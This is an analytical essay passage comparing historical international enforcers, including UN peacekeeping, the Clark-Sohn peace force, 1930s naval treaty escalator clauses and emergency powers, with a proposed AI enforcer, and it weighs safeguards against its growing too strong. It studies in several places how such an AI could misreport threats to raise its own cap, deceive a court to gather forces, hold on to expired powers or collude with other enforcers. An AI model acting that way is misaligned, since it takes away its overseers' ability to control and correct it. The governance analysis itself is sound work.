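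About 800,000 people died in the 1994 genocide in Rwanda, and later inquiries concluded that a modest international force could have prevented much of the killing. Nineteen governments had arrangements with the United Nations to keep troops on standby, but none agreed to contribute when the Security Council decided in May to enlarge its mission in Rwanda. Afterwards the secretary-general asked 60 governments for soldiers to protect 1.2 million refugees in camps in Zaire, and none offered any. Governments had the soldiers but did not want to risk them in a distant conflict.

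At Srebrenica in Bosnia the following year, the peacekeepers really were too weak. A Dutch battalion, outnumbered and outgunned, stood by while Serbian forces rounded up and killed about 8,000 Muslim men and boys. Here too, governments had decided how many soldiers to send and what they were allowed to do. France's president proposed retaking the town, and Britain replied that the force had no mandate to go to war. Brian Urquhart, a former senior UN official, blamed such failures partly on divided command. Peacekeepers answer to their own governments as well as to the United Nations, and those governments want to avoid casualties.

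Weak forces have often done well in less hostile conditions. In a 2019 review cited by Lopez-Claros and colleagues, Barbara Walter, Lise Howard and Page Fortna report that dozens of researchers using different data and methods have found that peacekeeping substantially reduces violence. Most of these missions arrived with the consent of the warring parties. They are good evidence that a lightly armed enforcer can stop mistrust from restarting a war that neither side wants. They provide little evidence about whether it could stop a strong country determined to fight. In 1992, Secretary-General Boutros Boutros-Ghali conceded that UN forces might never be able to deal with a major modern army.

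### Cold War plans for a world police force

While the United Nations failed to agree on 5,000 guards, several Americans were designing far more powerful forces. *Atoms for Police* (Musto, 2020) recounts that in 1944 James Conant, the president of Harvard, sketched an international commission that would keep a nuclear arsenal in Canada. An air force and 10,000 guards would protect the bombs. If any commission members tried to seize the arsenal for their own country, the guards could bomb that country, even if it was the United States or Canada. By October 1945 Conant had doubts, and he wrote to the lawyer Grenville Clark that the atomic bomb was an ideal weapon for an international force, but that a small group in sole control of it "might be captured by some ideology or some leader".

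Harold Stassen, a former governor of Minnesota, publicly proposed a nuclear-armed UN air force in the same year. President Truman's administration rejected the idea, partly because it wanted to keep the American monopoly on the bomb. According to Musto, the idea lasted through two more administrations, until Soviet and public opposition ended it in the early 1960s.

Clark and the legal scholar Louis Sohn published the most detailed plan, *World Peace Through World Law*, in 1958. Baratta explains in *The Clark-Sohn Plan* that all countries would disarm in stages over ten years, leaving a World Peace Force as the only military force on Earth. An assembly elected by the world's people would control it, and no country would have a veto. Clark and Sohn proposed a standing force of 200,000 to 600,000 professionals and a reserve of 600,000 to 1.2 million.

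*Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* (1965) lists safeguards against a takeover by a proposed United Nations peace force. No country's citizens could make up more than 3 per cent of the force, or 18,000 people in a standing force of 600,000. Citizens of at least 17 countries would therefore have to join a mutiny before the mutineers outnumbered everyone else. Citizens of the twelve most populous countries, including the United States, the Soviet Union, China and India, could not serve in the top command, and the force could have no bases in those countries. Its main bases would be on easily defended islands and peninsulas, and Sohn suggested places such as Iceland, Malta and Ceylon. He also wanted a committee of five or seven people from small countries to command the force, so that no general could become a new Caesar.

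Lopez-Claros and colleagues have since adapted the plan for today's world. They double the maximum size of the standing force to 1.2 million, about 6 per cent of the world's active military personnel, and relax the limit on each nationality to 5 per cent. No unit of more than 100 could come from a single country. To stop anyone from gaining an advantage by seizing weapons, they would spread the force's arms and factories over at least 11 regions, with no more than a tenth in any one region. The force would have no weapons of mass destruction.

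None of this would have made the Peace Force weak enough for its members to defeat. A force of 600,000 was small beside the armies of the time, but it would have had a decisive advantage over disarmed countries. Clark and Sohn limited its size but limited everyone else even more, and relied on its mixed membership to keep it safe.

*Character and Mission of a United Nations Peace Force* found the safeguards unconvincing. Excluding the twelve largest countries would shift military importance from the strongest parts of the world to the weakest, and Clark and Sohn gave no evidence that this could work. The article also examined a 1962 American disarmament proposal under which no state could challenge the peace force. It pointed out that such a force could not depend on any state's factories, because the state might withhold supplies. If an enforcer were that independent, communities could not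 disable it by cutting off its energy when it was faulty.

Thomas Schelling's *Strategic Problems of an International Armed Force* (1963) examines what a force of this kind would do. Its hardest task would be dealing with industrial countries that had once had nuclear weapons and could rearm because they still had their engineers and factories. Schelling did not expect anyone to find an ideal strategy for the force, since the United States and the Soviet Union had enough trouble finding their own. He noted that NATO could not plan for some contingencies because even acknowledging them was too politically sensitive. An international force would face a worse version of this problem, because it would have to plan for war against the countries that paid for it.

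The location of the bases illustrates the difficulty. Suppose a country needs ten weeks to build its first bombs, and inspectors notice after six. A force that needs six weeks to bring an army from an island would arrive two weeks late, but one that already had troops near the factories could close them within days. In a 1964 essay, Schelling therefore suggested basing the force inside the large industrial countries, the opposite of Clark and Sohn's rule. But a hostile government could surround those troops more easily, and its citizens might see them as an occupying army.

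Schelling was still worried about rearmament 45 years later. A passage from his essay in Marginal Revolution's *A world without nuclear weapons?* (2009) describes a disarmed world in which a dozen or more countries have plans to rebuild their bombs at short notice and to attack one another's nuclear facilities first. Every crisis would be a nuclear crisis, because the first country to get a few weapons could coerce the rest. An enforcer therefore has to be strong enough to match what communities could build before it responds, which may be far more than they have now. The most dangerous community might be one that has no warships but could build them quickly in a thousand automated factories.

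In September 1961, the United States and the Soviet Union agreed on principles for complete disarmament and a UN peace force, but they went no further. Baratta blames the Cuban missile crisis, the Vietnam War and the habits of a world without common laws. Since nobody has built such a force, the plans show which problems careful people foresaw, but not which solutions would work.

### How far the record applies to an AI

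Failures are overrepresented in this record. People remember the League of Nations because it failed, while the German Confederation's half-century without a major war between its members gets less attention. Looking only at weak enforcers also leaves out the ones that grew too strong. In 478 BC, Greek cities formed an alliance under Athens, now called the Delian League, to defend themselves against Persia. Most members came to pay Athens instead of providing ships. Athens then had the only large fleet, and it used force against cities that tried to leave.

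The record weakens the argument that communities will more readily consent to a limited enforcer. Every great power objected to Lie's guard, though it could not have threatened any of them. The United States also rejected Stassen's nuclear air force, which could have threatened everyone. Governments seem to have objected to any force that might act against their interests, whatever its size. An AI might change this if inspectors could show each community exactly when it would act, which nobody could do for an army of 5,000 people. But a powerful community might then refuse because it understood the rules perfectly and wanted to remain free to break them.

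An AI's greatest advantage over these human enforcers is that its founders can commit it in advance. Protecting Abyssinia and Rwanda required governments to accept sacrifices during a crisis, and they declined. An AI could have standing orders to close a canal to any invader once a court had confirmed the invasion. It would use machines instead of soldiers, who have families at home and also answer to their own governments. However, members' approval is also an external check, and removing it would let a mistaken enforcer act as quickly as a sound one. Communities could instead let the enforcer proceed unless a majority voted to stop it. The 19 governments that sent nobody to Rwanda would then have had to vote against a rescue to stop it, which is harder to defend in public than doing nothing.

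An AI enforcer could keep trained copies ready everywhere and avoid the slow mobilisation that hurt Prussia's opponents in 1866. But copies of one AI would share every fault, as Forethought's nightwatchmen might. Clark and Sohn's limit on each nationality relied on mixing people who were unlikely to go wrong together. Similar protection for AI would require several enforcers built by different teams.

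An AI enforcer's biggest disadvantage compared with these human enforcers is how fast its members might grow. Prussia's population took about half a century to double after 1815, yet by 1866 the German Confederation still had not adapted its arrangements to a stronger Prussia. A community of machines might double its strength in a year, before human negotiators had decided whether to change the enforcer's caps. The naval treaties of the 1930s let their signatories exceed some limits if a non-signatory did, but battleships took years to build, which left time for diplomacy.

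## Can an enforcer's strength rise with need and still stay limited?

A fixed cap on an enforcer's strength will eventually leave it weaker than any community that keeps growing, but without a cap the enforcer may become stronger than all of them. To avoid both outcomes, communities could tie the cap to their own strength, lend the enforcer forces when it needs them, raise the cap during emergencies, divide the job among several enforcers, or limit their own growth. Governments have tried something like each of these, with mixed results.

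### A cap that follows the strongest community

An indexed cap on the enforcer's strength moves with a measured quantity. The communities might set the cap at twice the strength of the strongest community, with a ceiling at half of their combined strength so that they could still overrule the enforcer. If 20 communities each had strength 1 and one grew to 4, the cap would rise from 2 to 8, still below the ceiling of 11.5.

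The main naval powers wrote clauses of this kind into two treaties in the 1930s. The 1930 treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, limited the tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines that the United States, Britain and Japan could have. France and Italy did not accept these limits, so the treaty let any of the three exceed its own limit if it thought an outside country's shipbuilding materially affected its security. It first had to tell the other two by how much and why, and they could then make proportionate increases. This became known as the escalator clause.

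Britain used it in July 1936 to keep 40,000 tons of old destroyers on top of its limit of 150,000. The New Zealand Herald's *Competitive Naval Policies* (1936) attributes the decision partly to other European countries building or planning more than 70 submarines. The United States announced that it must do the same, and Japan said it would keep extra destroyers and submarines. A problem that began in the Mediterranean had spread to the Pacific, where neither the United States nor Japan gave convincing reasons for keeping the ships.

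Nobody checked whether the increases matched the threat. Robert Bingham, the American ambassador in London, reported in *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom to the Secretary of State* that the British could not see how Japan had arrived at its figure of 15,598 tons of old submarines. The United States later told Japan that it could be "the sole judge" of whether its security required the increases, provided it formally invoked the clause, according to Turner and Dooman's *Memorandum by Messrs. William T. Turner and Eugene H. Dooman*.

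Britain, France and the United States signed the next treaty in 1936 without Japan. Under the text in NavWeaps' *Treaty for the Limitation of Naval Armament*, the largest gun allowed on a battleship would rise from 14 inches to 16 if any country that had signed an earlier naval treaty failed to accept the 14-inch limit by April 1937. This clause required no judgment about threats, and the limit rose because Japan did not accept the 14-inch limit. The 35,000-ton limit on a battleship's size was harder to change. A member could exceed it if an outside country built, bought or authorised a larger ship, but it first had to notify the other members, try to agree with them on the smallest possible departure, and wait three months.

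By early 1938, governments had repeatedly heard that Japan was building larger battleships. The American secretary of state, Cordell Hull, admitted in *The Secretary of State to the Chargé in the United Kingdom* (1938) that there was "no completely convincing evidence" of this, but he still wanted to lift the limit on battleship size without setting a new one. According to Papers Past's *Naval Force*, Britain reasoned that it had to treat the reports as substantially correct because Japan had refused to deny them. Japanese naval circles replied that a weaker navy needs secrecy, and that Japan would have to build bigger ships if others did. In June, the members agreed on a new limit of 45,000 tons. The minister in charge of the British navy told Parliament that this was more than Britain had wanted but the lowest figure the members could agree on, according to Hansard's *HC Deb 30 June 1938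 vol 337 cc2130-2* (1938).

The reports were true, but the estimates were far too low. According to NavWeaps, most of the foreign naval attachés in Tokyo guessed about 45,000 tons, and American naval intelligence was still estimating 35,000 as late as October 1942. Experts did not raise the figure to 60,000 or more until 1944, after an aircraft had photographed one of the ships. If governments could misjudge a battleship this badly, communities could easily misjudge a rival's AI systems, which are much easier to hide.

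Whoever measures the communities' strength may also have a reason to lie. A community that wants a weak enforcer will understate its own strength, and its rivals will overstate it. Letting the enforcer measure is worse, because it knows more about threats than its overseers do and would gain directly from exaggerating them. Suppose the strongest community has strength 4 and the other 19 have 1 each. If the enforcer reports the 4 as 6, its cap rises from 8 to 12, which is more than the 11.5 at which the communities can be sure of overruling it. The ceiling wouldn't stop it, because the same false report raises the communities' reported combined strength from 23 to 25, and half of that is 12.5.

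Independent inspectors, whose budgets don't depend on what they find, could do the measuring instead. Communities could also copy the 1936 treaty's advance notice rule. Members had to describe each new warship at least four months before starting to build it, so any unannounced warship was a violation, whatever its size.

Even an accurate index can start an arms race. Suppose the enforcer may be twice as strong as a community, but the community is nervous and wants at least 60 per cent of the enforcer's strength. Each round of building then makes both 20 per cent stronger, and after ten rounds they are about six times as strong. A community content with half of the enforcer's strength would have no reason to build more. The index's stability therefore depends on how much the communities trust the enforcer.

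The three-month wait was short compared with the years it took to build a battleship, but a community whose strength doubled every month would become eight times as strong during the wait. The escalator clause also allowed only increases. Once a member had departed from the limits on ship size, it could keep doing so until the treaty expired. An enforcer's cap would have to come down again when a strong community declined or split, and somebody would have to confirm that the enforcer had disarmed. The 1930 treaty shows how to check this for ships. The owner of a warship due for scrapping had to remove its guns, ammunition, torpedoes and radio equipment, usually within six months of the replacement's completion, before breaking the ship up.

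### Borrowing strength from loyal communities

Communities can instead keep the enforcer small and reinforce it only when a violator is too strong for it to handle alone. In the earlier example of 19 communities of strength 1 and a violator of strength 8, the enforcer needed a strength of 16 but could have at most 13.5. If the 19 communities lend half their strength, or 9.5 in all, the enforcer needs only 6.5 of its own, so it can again be strong enough to enforce the rules while staying within its limit.

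The range may stay open even if about half of the 19 refuse, depending on the violator. If the strongest community would not help the others overrule a faulty enforcer, the limit falls from 13.5 to 9.5.

| Communities that lend half their strength | Strength the enforcer needs | Safe if the strongest community would help overrule it (13.5 or less)? | Safe if it would stay out (9.5 or less)? |
|---|---|---|---|
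| 19 | 6.5 | Yes | Yes |
| 13 | 9.5 | Yes | Barely |
| 10 | 11 | Yes | No |
| 5 | 13.5 | Barely | No |
| None | 16 | No | No |

The communities have to choose the enforcer's strength before they know how many of them will respond. If they choose 6.5 and only ten respond, the enforcer fights with a strength of 11.5 against 8, and its chance of winning under McMahon and Slantchev's contest function falls from 67 to 59 per cent. If each community joins only when it thinks the chance is at least 60 per cent, the ten that were willing will not join either, and the enforcer's chance falls to 45 per cent.

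Swiss cantons answered a call for troops in 1847, while governments ignored one over Rwanda in 1994. Formal promises to help allow either response. The North Atlantic Treaty of 1949 obliges each member to help an ally under attack by taking "such action as it deems necessary", which could be very little.

An AI enforcer could make the call-up more reliable if communities set aside warships in advance and programmed them to join it as soon as a court confirmed a violation. But an enforcer that deceived the court could then assemble a strength of 16, while the 19 lenders would have only 9.5 left between them. A recall switch for each community would protect it from a rogue enforcer, but would also let it desert a good one mid-war. As a compromise, each community could decide for itself whether to send its ships, and the lenders could vote on whether to bring them home.

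### Emergency powers that expire

The communities could also raise the cap for a limited time. During an invasion, they might let the enforcer grow from strength 5 to 10 for 90 days. After that, the extra ships would stop accepting its orders unless the communities renewed their permission.

In emergencies, the Roman Republic appointed dictators for at most six months, and for about 300 years they gave up the office on time. Sulla took the office with no time limit in 82 BC, and Caesar became dictator for life in 44 BC. Both had armies that had already fought for them against other Romans, so nobody could hold them to the six-month limit.

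Modern emergency powers have often outlasted their original expiry dates, usually through renewal. Britain passed its Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act for six months in 1974, and kept renewing or replacing it until it passed a permanent law in 2000. The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001 included 16 surveillance powers with an expiry date. Congress made 14 of them permanent in 2006, and the other two lapsed only in 2020. Under the National Emergencies Act of 1976, an American emergency ends after a year unless the president renews it. Presidents have renewed the one over Iran every year since 1979, and roughly half of the 90 or so emergencies they have declared under the act were still in force in 2025.

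That last figure probably overstates the problem, because many of these emergencies are the legal basis for economic sanctions. Some powers do expire as planned. Most of the temporary powers in Britain's Coronavirus Act ended in March 2022, two years after Parliament passed it. The famous cases show that an expiry date is a weak safeguard when renewal is easy, but they are not a random sample, so they cannot show how often emergency powers outlast their cause.

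Whether emergency powers stay limited depends largely on who has to act to extend or end them. The American president can renew an emergency alone, and can veto a resolution of Congress to end it, as Donald Trump did in 2019 over the emergency at the Mexican border. The legal scholar Bruce Ackerman proposed a stricter rule in *The Emergency Constitution* (2004). A simple majority of the legislature could approve the first two months, but extensions would require 60, then 70, then 80 per cent. South Africa's constitution is milder, requiring 60 per cent for every extension after the first.

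If each of 20 communities had one vote, Ackerman's rule would require 11 votes, then 12, 14 and 16 as the emergency continued. Any five communities could therefore end the emergency after six months. This protects them against an enforcer that prolongs a crisis to keep its extra ships, but an aggressor with four allies could also wait six months and then end the emergency.

An AI enforcer keeps what it learned while building a weapon even after its permission to use the weapon expires. Expiry dates also rely on the enforcer to give up its extra forces just after a threat has gone, when a guardian has the most to gain from rebelling, so the communities should be able to disable those forces without its cooperation.

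### Several enforcers instead of one

Dividing the job among several enforcers would let their combined strength rise while each stayed weak enough for the others to restrain. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future* suggests separate systems for stopping biological attacks, blocking unsafe AI and negotiating between countries. Separating functions limits what each system knows and does, but it may not limit what each could do. For example, if one system decides, another checks the decision and a third commands the warships, the third could ignore the other two unless the ships reject orders that those two haven't approved.

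As Forethought warned, using different designs to avoid a shared fault raises the chance that at least one is faulty. This objection is much stronger if each enforcer acts alone in its own territory than if the enforcers decide jointly. Suppose there are three designs, each with an independent 1 per cent chance of a serious flaw. If each has its own territory, the chance that at least one territory has a faulty enforcer is about 3 per cent. If all three serve every territory and any action needs two votes, the chance that faulty designs control the decision is only about 0.03 per cent.

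Real designs are not fully independent. In 1986 the computer scientists John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which 27 programmers separately wrote a program to the same specification. Most of the programs were very reliable, but in a million tests they failed together far more often than independent programs would have, partly because different people made similar mistakes on the hard parts of the problem. If there were a 0.5 per cent chance of a flaw that affected all three enforcers, it would be far larger than the 0.03 per cent. Teams that train on similar data, copy one another's methods or work from the same ambiguous rules should expect some shared flaws.

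The number of enforcers also matters in a fight. If there are two of equal strength, neither can reliably restrain the other. If there are three of strength 3, any two have a two-to-one lead over the third. If all three colluded, 20 communities of strength 1 could still overrule their combined strength of 9. Three enforcers of strength 4 would restrain one another equally well, but the communities could not overrule their combined strength of 12. Dividing the enforcer therefore protects against one part going wrong, but it raises the safe total only if the communities are confident that the parts won't collude.

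Evidence from human security forces is mixed. In *Preventing Coups d'État* (2018), the political scientist Erica De Bruin studied 110 countries and found that coups were less likely to succeed where rulers had armed units outside the regular army. But creating such a unit raised the risk of a coup attempt the following year, apparently because the army saw it as a threat. Communities would be safer establishing all their enforcers at once than adding a rival to one that already holds power.

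Enforcers with separate territories can also stop cooperating. After the Second World War, the United States, Britain, France and the Soviet Union each governed a zone of Germany, and a joint council had to agree unanimously on common policies. The Soviet representative walked out in 1948, and within two years the zones had become two hostile states. Neyman raises a similar worry about American and Chinese watchmen overseeing each other's side. If the American watchman tried to stop an invasion of Taiwan and the Chinese watchman tried to block that intervention, it is not clear who would settle the dispute. Three enforcers could at least settle it by majority vote, though the outvoted one would still have ships it could use to resist.

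### Limits on the communities

The communities could agree to slow their own growth instead of strengthening the enforcer. The most detailed recent plan of this type is *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) describes it as a wish list, not a prediction. Axios' *First look* reports that the plan calls for an international agreement that would delay superintelligence to 2040 and would include a "verified slowdown" by the United States and China. AI companies would have to disclose nearly everything except the numbers that make up their models, so that outsiders could check their work.

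Plan A has no central enforcer. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* explains that each country would regulate its own companies, and everyone could verify what the others were doing. About 99 per cent of the computing power that matters for AI is in large data centres that countries could declare, and monitoring equipment might add 0.1 to 1 per cent to the cost of each new one. According to *What Plan A Cannot Verify*, the plan relies on "mutually assured compute destruction" to make cheating unprofitable. This threat uses what Schelling called the power to hurt, because it targets the data centres that a cheating country would most want to keep.

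The plan's authors give it, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that verification can replace trust, because countries would still have to trust the initial declarations, the monitoring equipment, the inspectors and whoever settles disputes. Many of the necessary systems also do not exist yet. *What Plan A Cannot Verify* accepts that threats can discourage deliberate cheating, but not that they can stop officials from reading ambiguous evidence in whatever way suits them, a problem governments also had in 1938 with Japan's battleships.

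An enforcer that polices growth has to watch much more than one that only upholds a ban on conquest, which can look mainly at fleets and borders. To cap AI development, an enforcer has to count the chips inside every community. It also has to monitor research, because better software lets the same chips do more. Plan A, for instance, would hold back progress in algorithms so that AI improved mainly through more computing power. Some of the plan's critics want to go further and punish researchers who share important discoveries, because a good enough algorithm could make even a small hidden computer dangerous. An enforcer with powers like these could interfere in nearly everything a modern community does, even if it were weak in a fight.

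Capping each community's share of total strength would intrude less than capping its size. Under the earlier assumptions, a workable range exists as long as no community has more than a quarter of the total. A limit of a fifth would leave some margin and still let a community grow indefinitely if the others kept up. For example, a community at the limit, with strength 20 in a total of 100, could grow to 30 once the others had grown from 80 to 120, so it would have a reason to share its technology with them. But inspectors would still have to measure every community's strength, and small communities could hold back a large one by refusing to grow.

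The naval treaties are a discouraging precedent for fixed shares. The 1930 treaty allowed Japan about 70 per cent of the American tonnage in destroyers and 60 per cent in the largest cruisers. Japan made clear from the start that it would not be bound beyond 1936, and it left the treaty system as soon as it could. NavWeaps quotes Japan's navy minister telling legislators in secret that, without treaties, Japan could build ships suited to its own needs and would no longer have to match its rivals in numbers. A community with a smaller share than it thinks it deserves may likewise comply only until it can leave safely.

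Strengthening everyone's defences avoids most of this measuring. If a victim's own defences halved the force needed to stop an attack, an enforcer facing a violator of strength 8 would need a strength of 8 instead of 16, which would keep it below the limit of 13.5. The strongest community could then have up to half of the total instead of a quarter.

Strong defences can also trap a community's own members. Ramsahoye describes an extreme case, a "meta-dystopia" in which every community is completely closed off and rulers might even design future members to share their community's values, so that nobody would want to leave. An enforcer that only guarded borders would treat this as peace. Communities could favour defences that do little to trap people, such as missile interceptors, and require every community to let the enforcer's inspectors speak to its members in private.

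### Checks that grow with the enforcer

The economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson argue in *The Narrow Corridor* (2019) that liberty depends on a balance between state and society. The state must be able to enforce laws and provide services, and society must be able to control the state. When the state becomes more capable, citizens have to organise better to restrain it, and their demands then push it to become more capable still. Acemoglu and Robinson call this the Red Queen effect, after the character in *Through the Looking-Glass* who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

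The race between a state and its society stops when one gets too far ahead. In a mathematical version of the argument, the side that has fallen behind stops investing because it can't hope to catch up. China is the main example of a state that overwhelmed its society. The Tiv of Nigeria are at the other extreme. They used accusations of witchcraft to bring down anyone who was becoming powerful, and so never developed a central authority that could settle their conflicts. Competition between near equals can produce a more capable state than either extreme.

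If the same is true of enforcers, the communities should let theirs grow only as fast as the institutions that check it, even when they need a stronger one. One way to do this is to test the inspectors before each increase. Engineers could hide 20 known faults in copies of the new version, and the communities would approve it only if inspectors found, say, 18 of them. If they found 12, the enforcer would stay as it was, even if a community was growing dangerously strong. The communities would then have to accept weaker deterrence for a while, call up their own forces or slow that community's growth.

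This would be expensive, and each community would prefer the others to pay. A levy could solve that, for example by adding 20 to the inspectors' budget for every 100 the communities add to the enforcer's. But money doesn't guarantee that the inspectors will keep up with the enforcer, especially if they depend on AI systems that share its blind spots.

*The Narrow Corridor* draws its theory from history, and it is easier to say that a country was in the corridor once the outcome is known. The societies it describes also had generations to respond to stronger states, while an enforcer might improve greatly between two council meetings. A good enforcer could also weaken its own checks unintentionally, because communities that have been at peace for a century may see little reason to keep practising how to overrule it. They could make the practice compulsory by switching the enforcer off for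 one day a year, without giving it the date in advance, and keeping the peace themselves.
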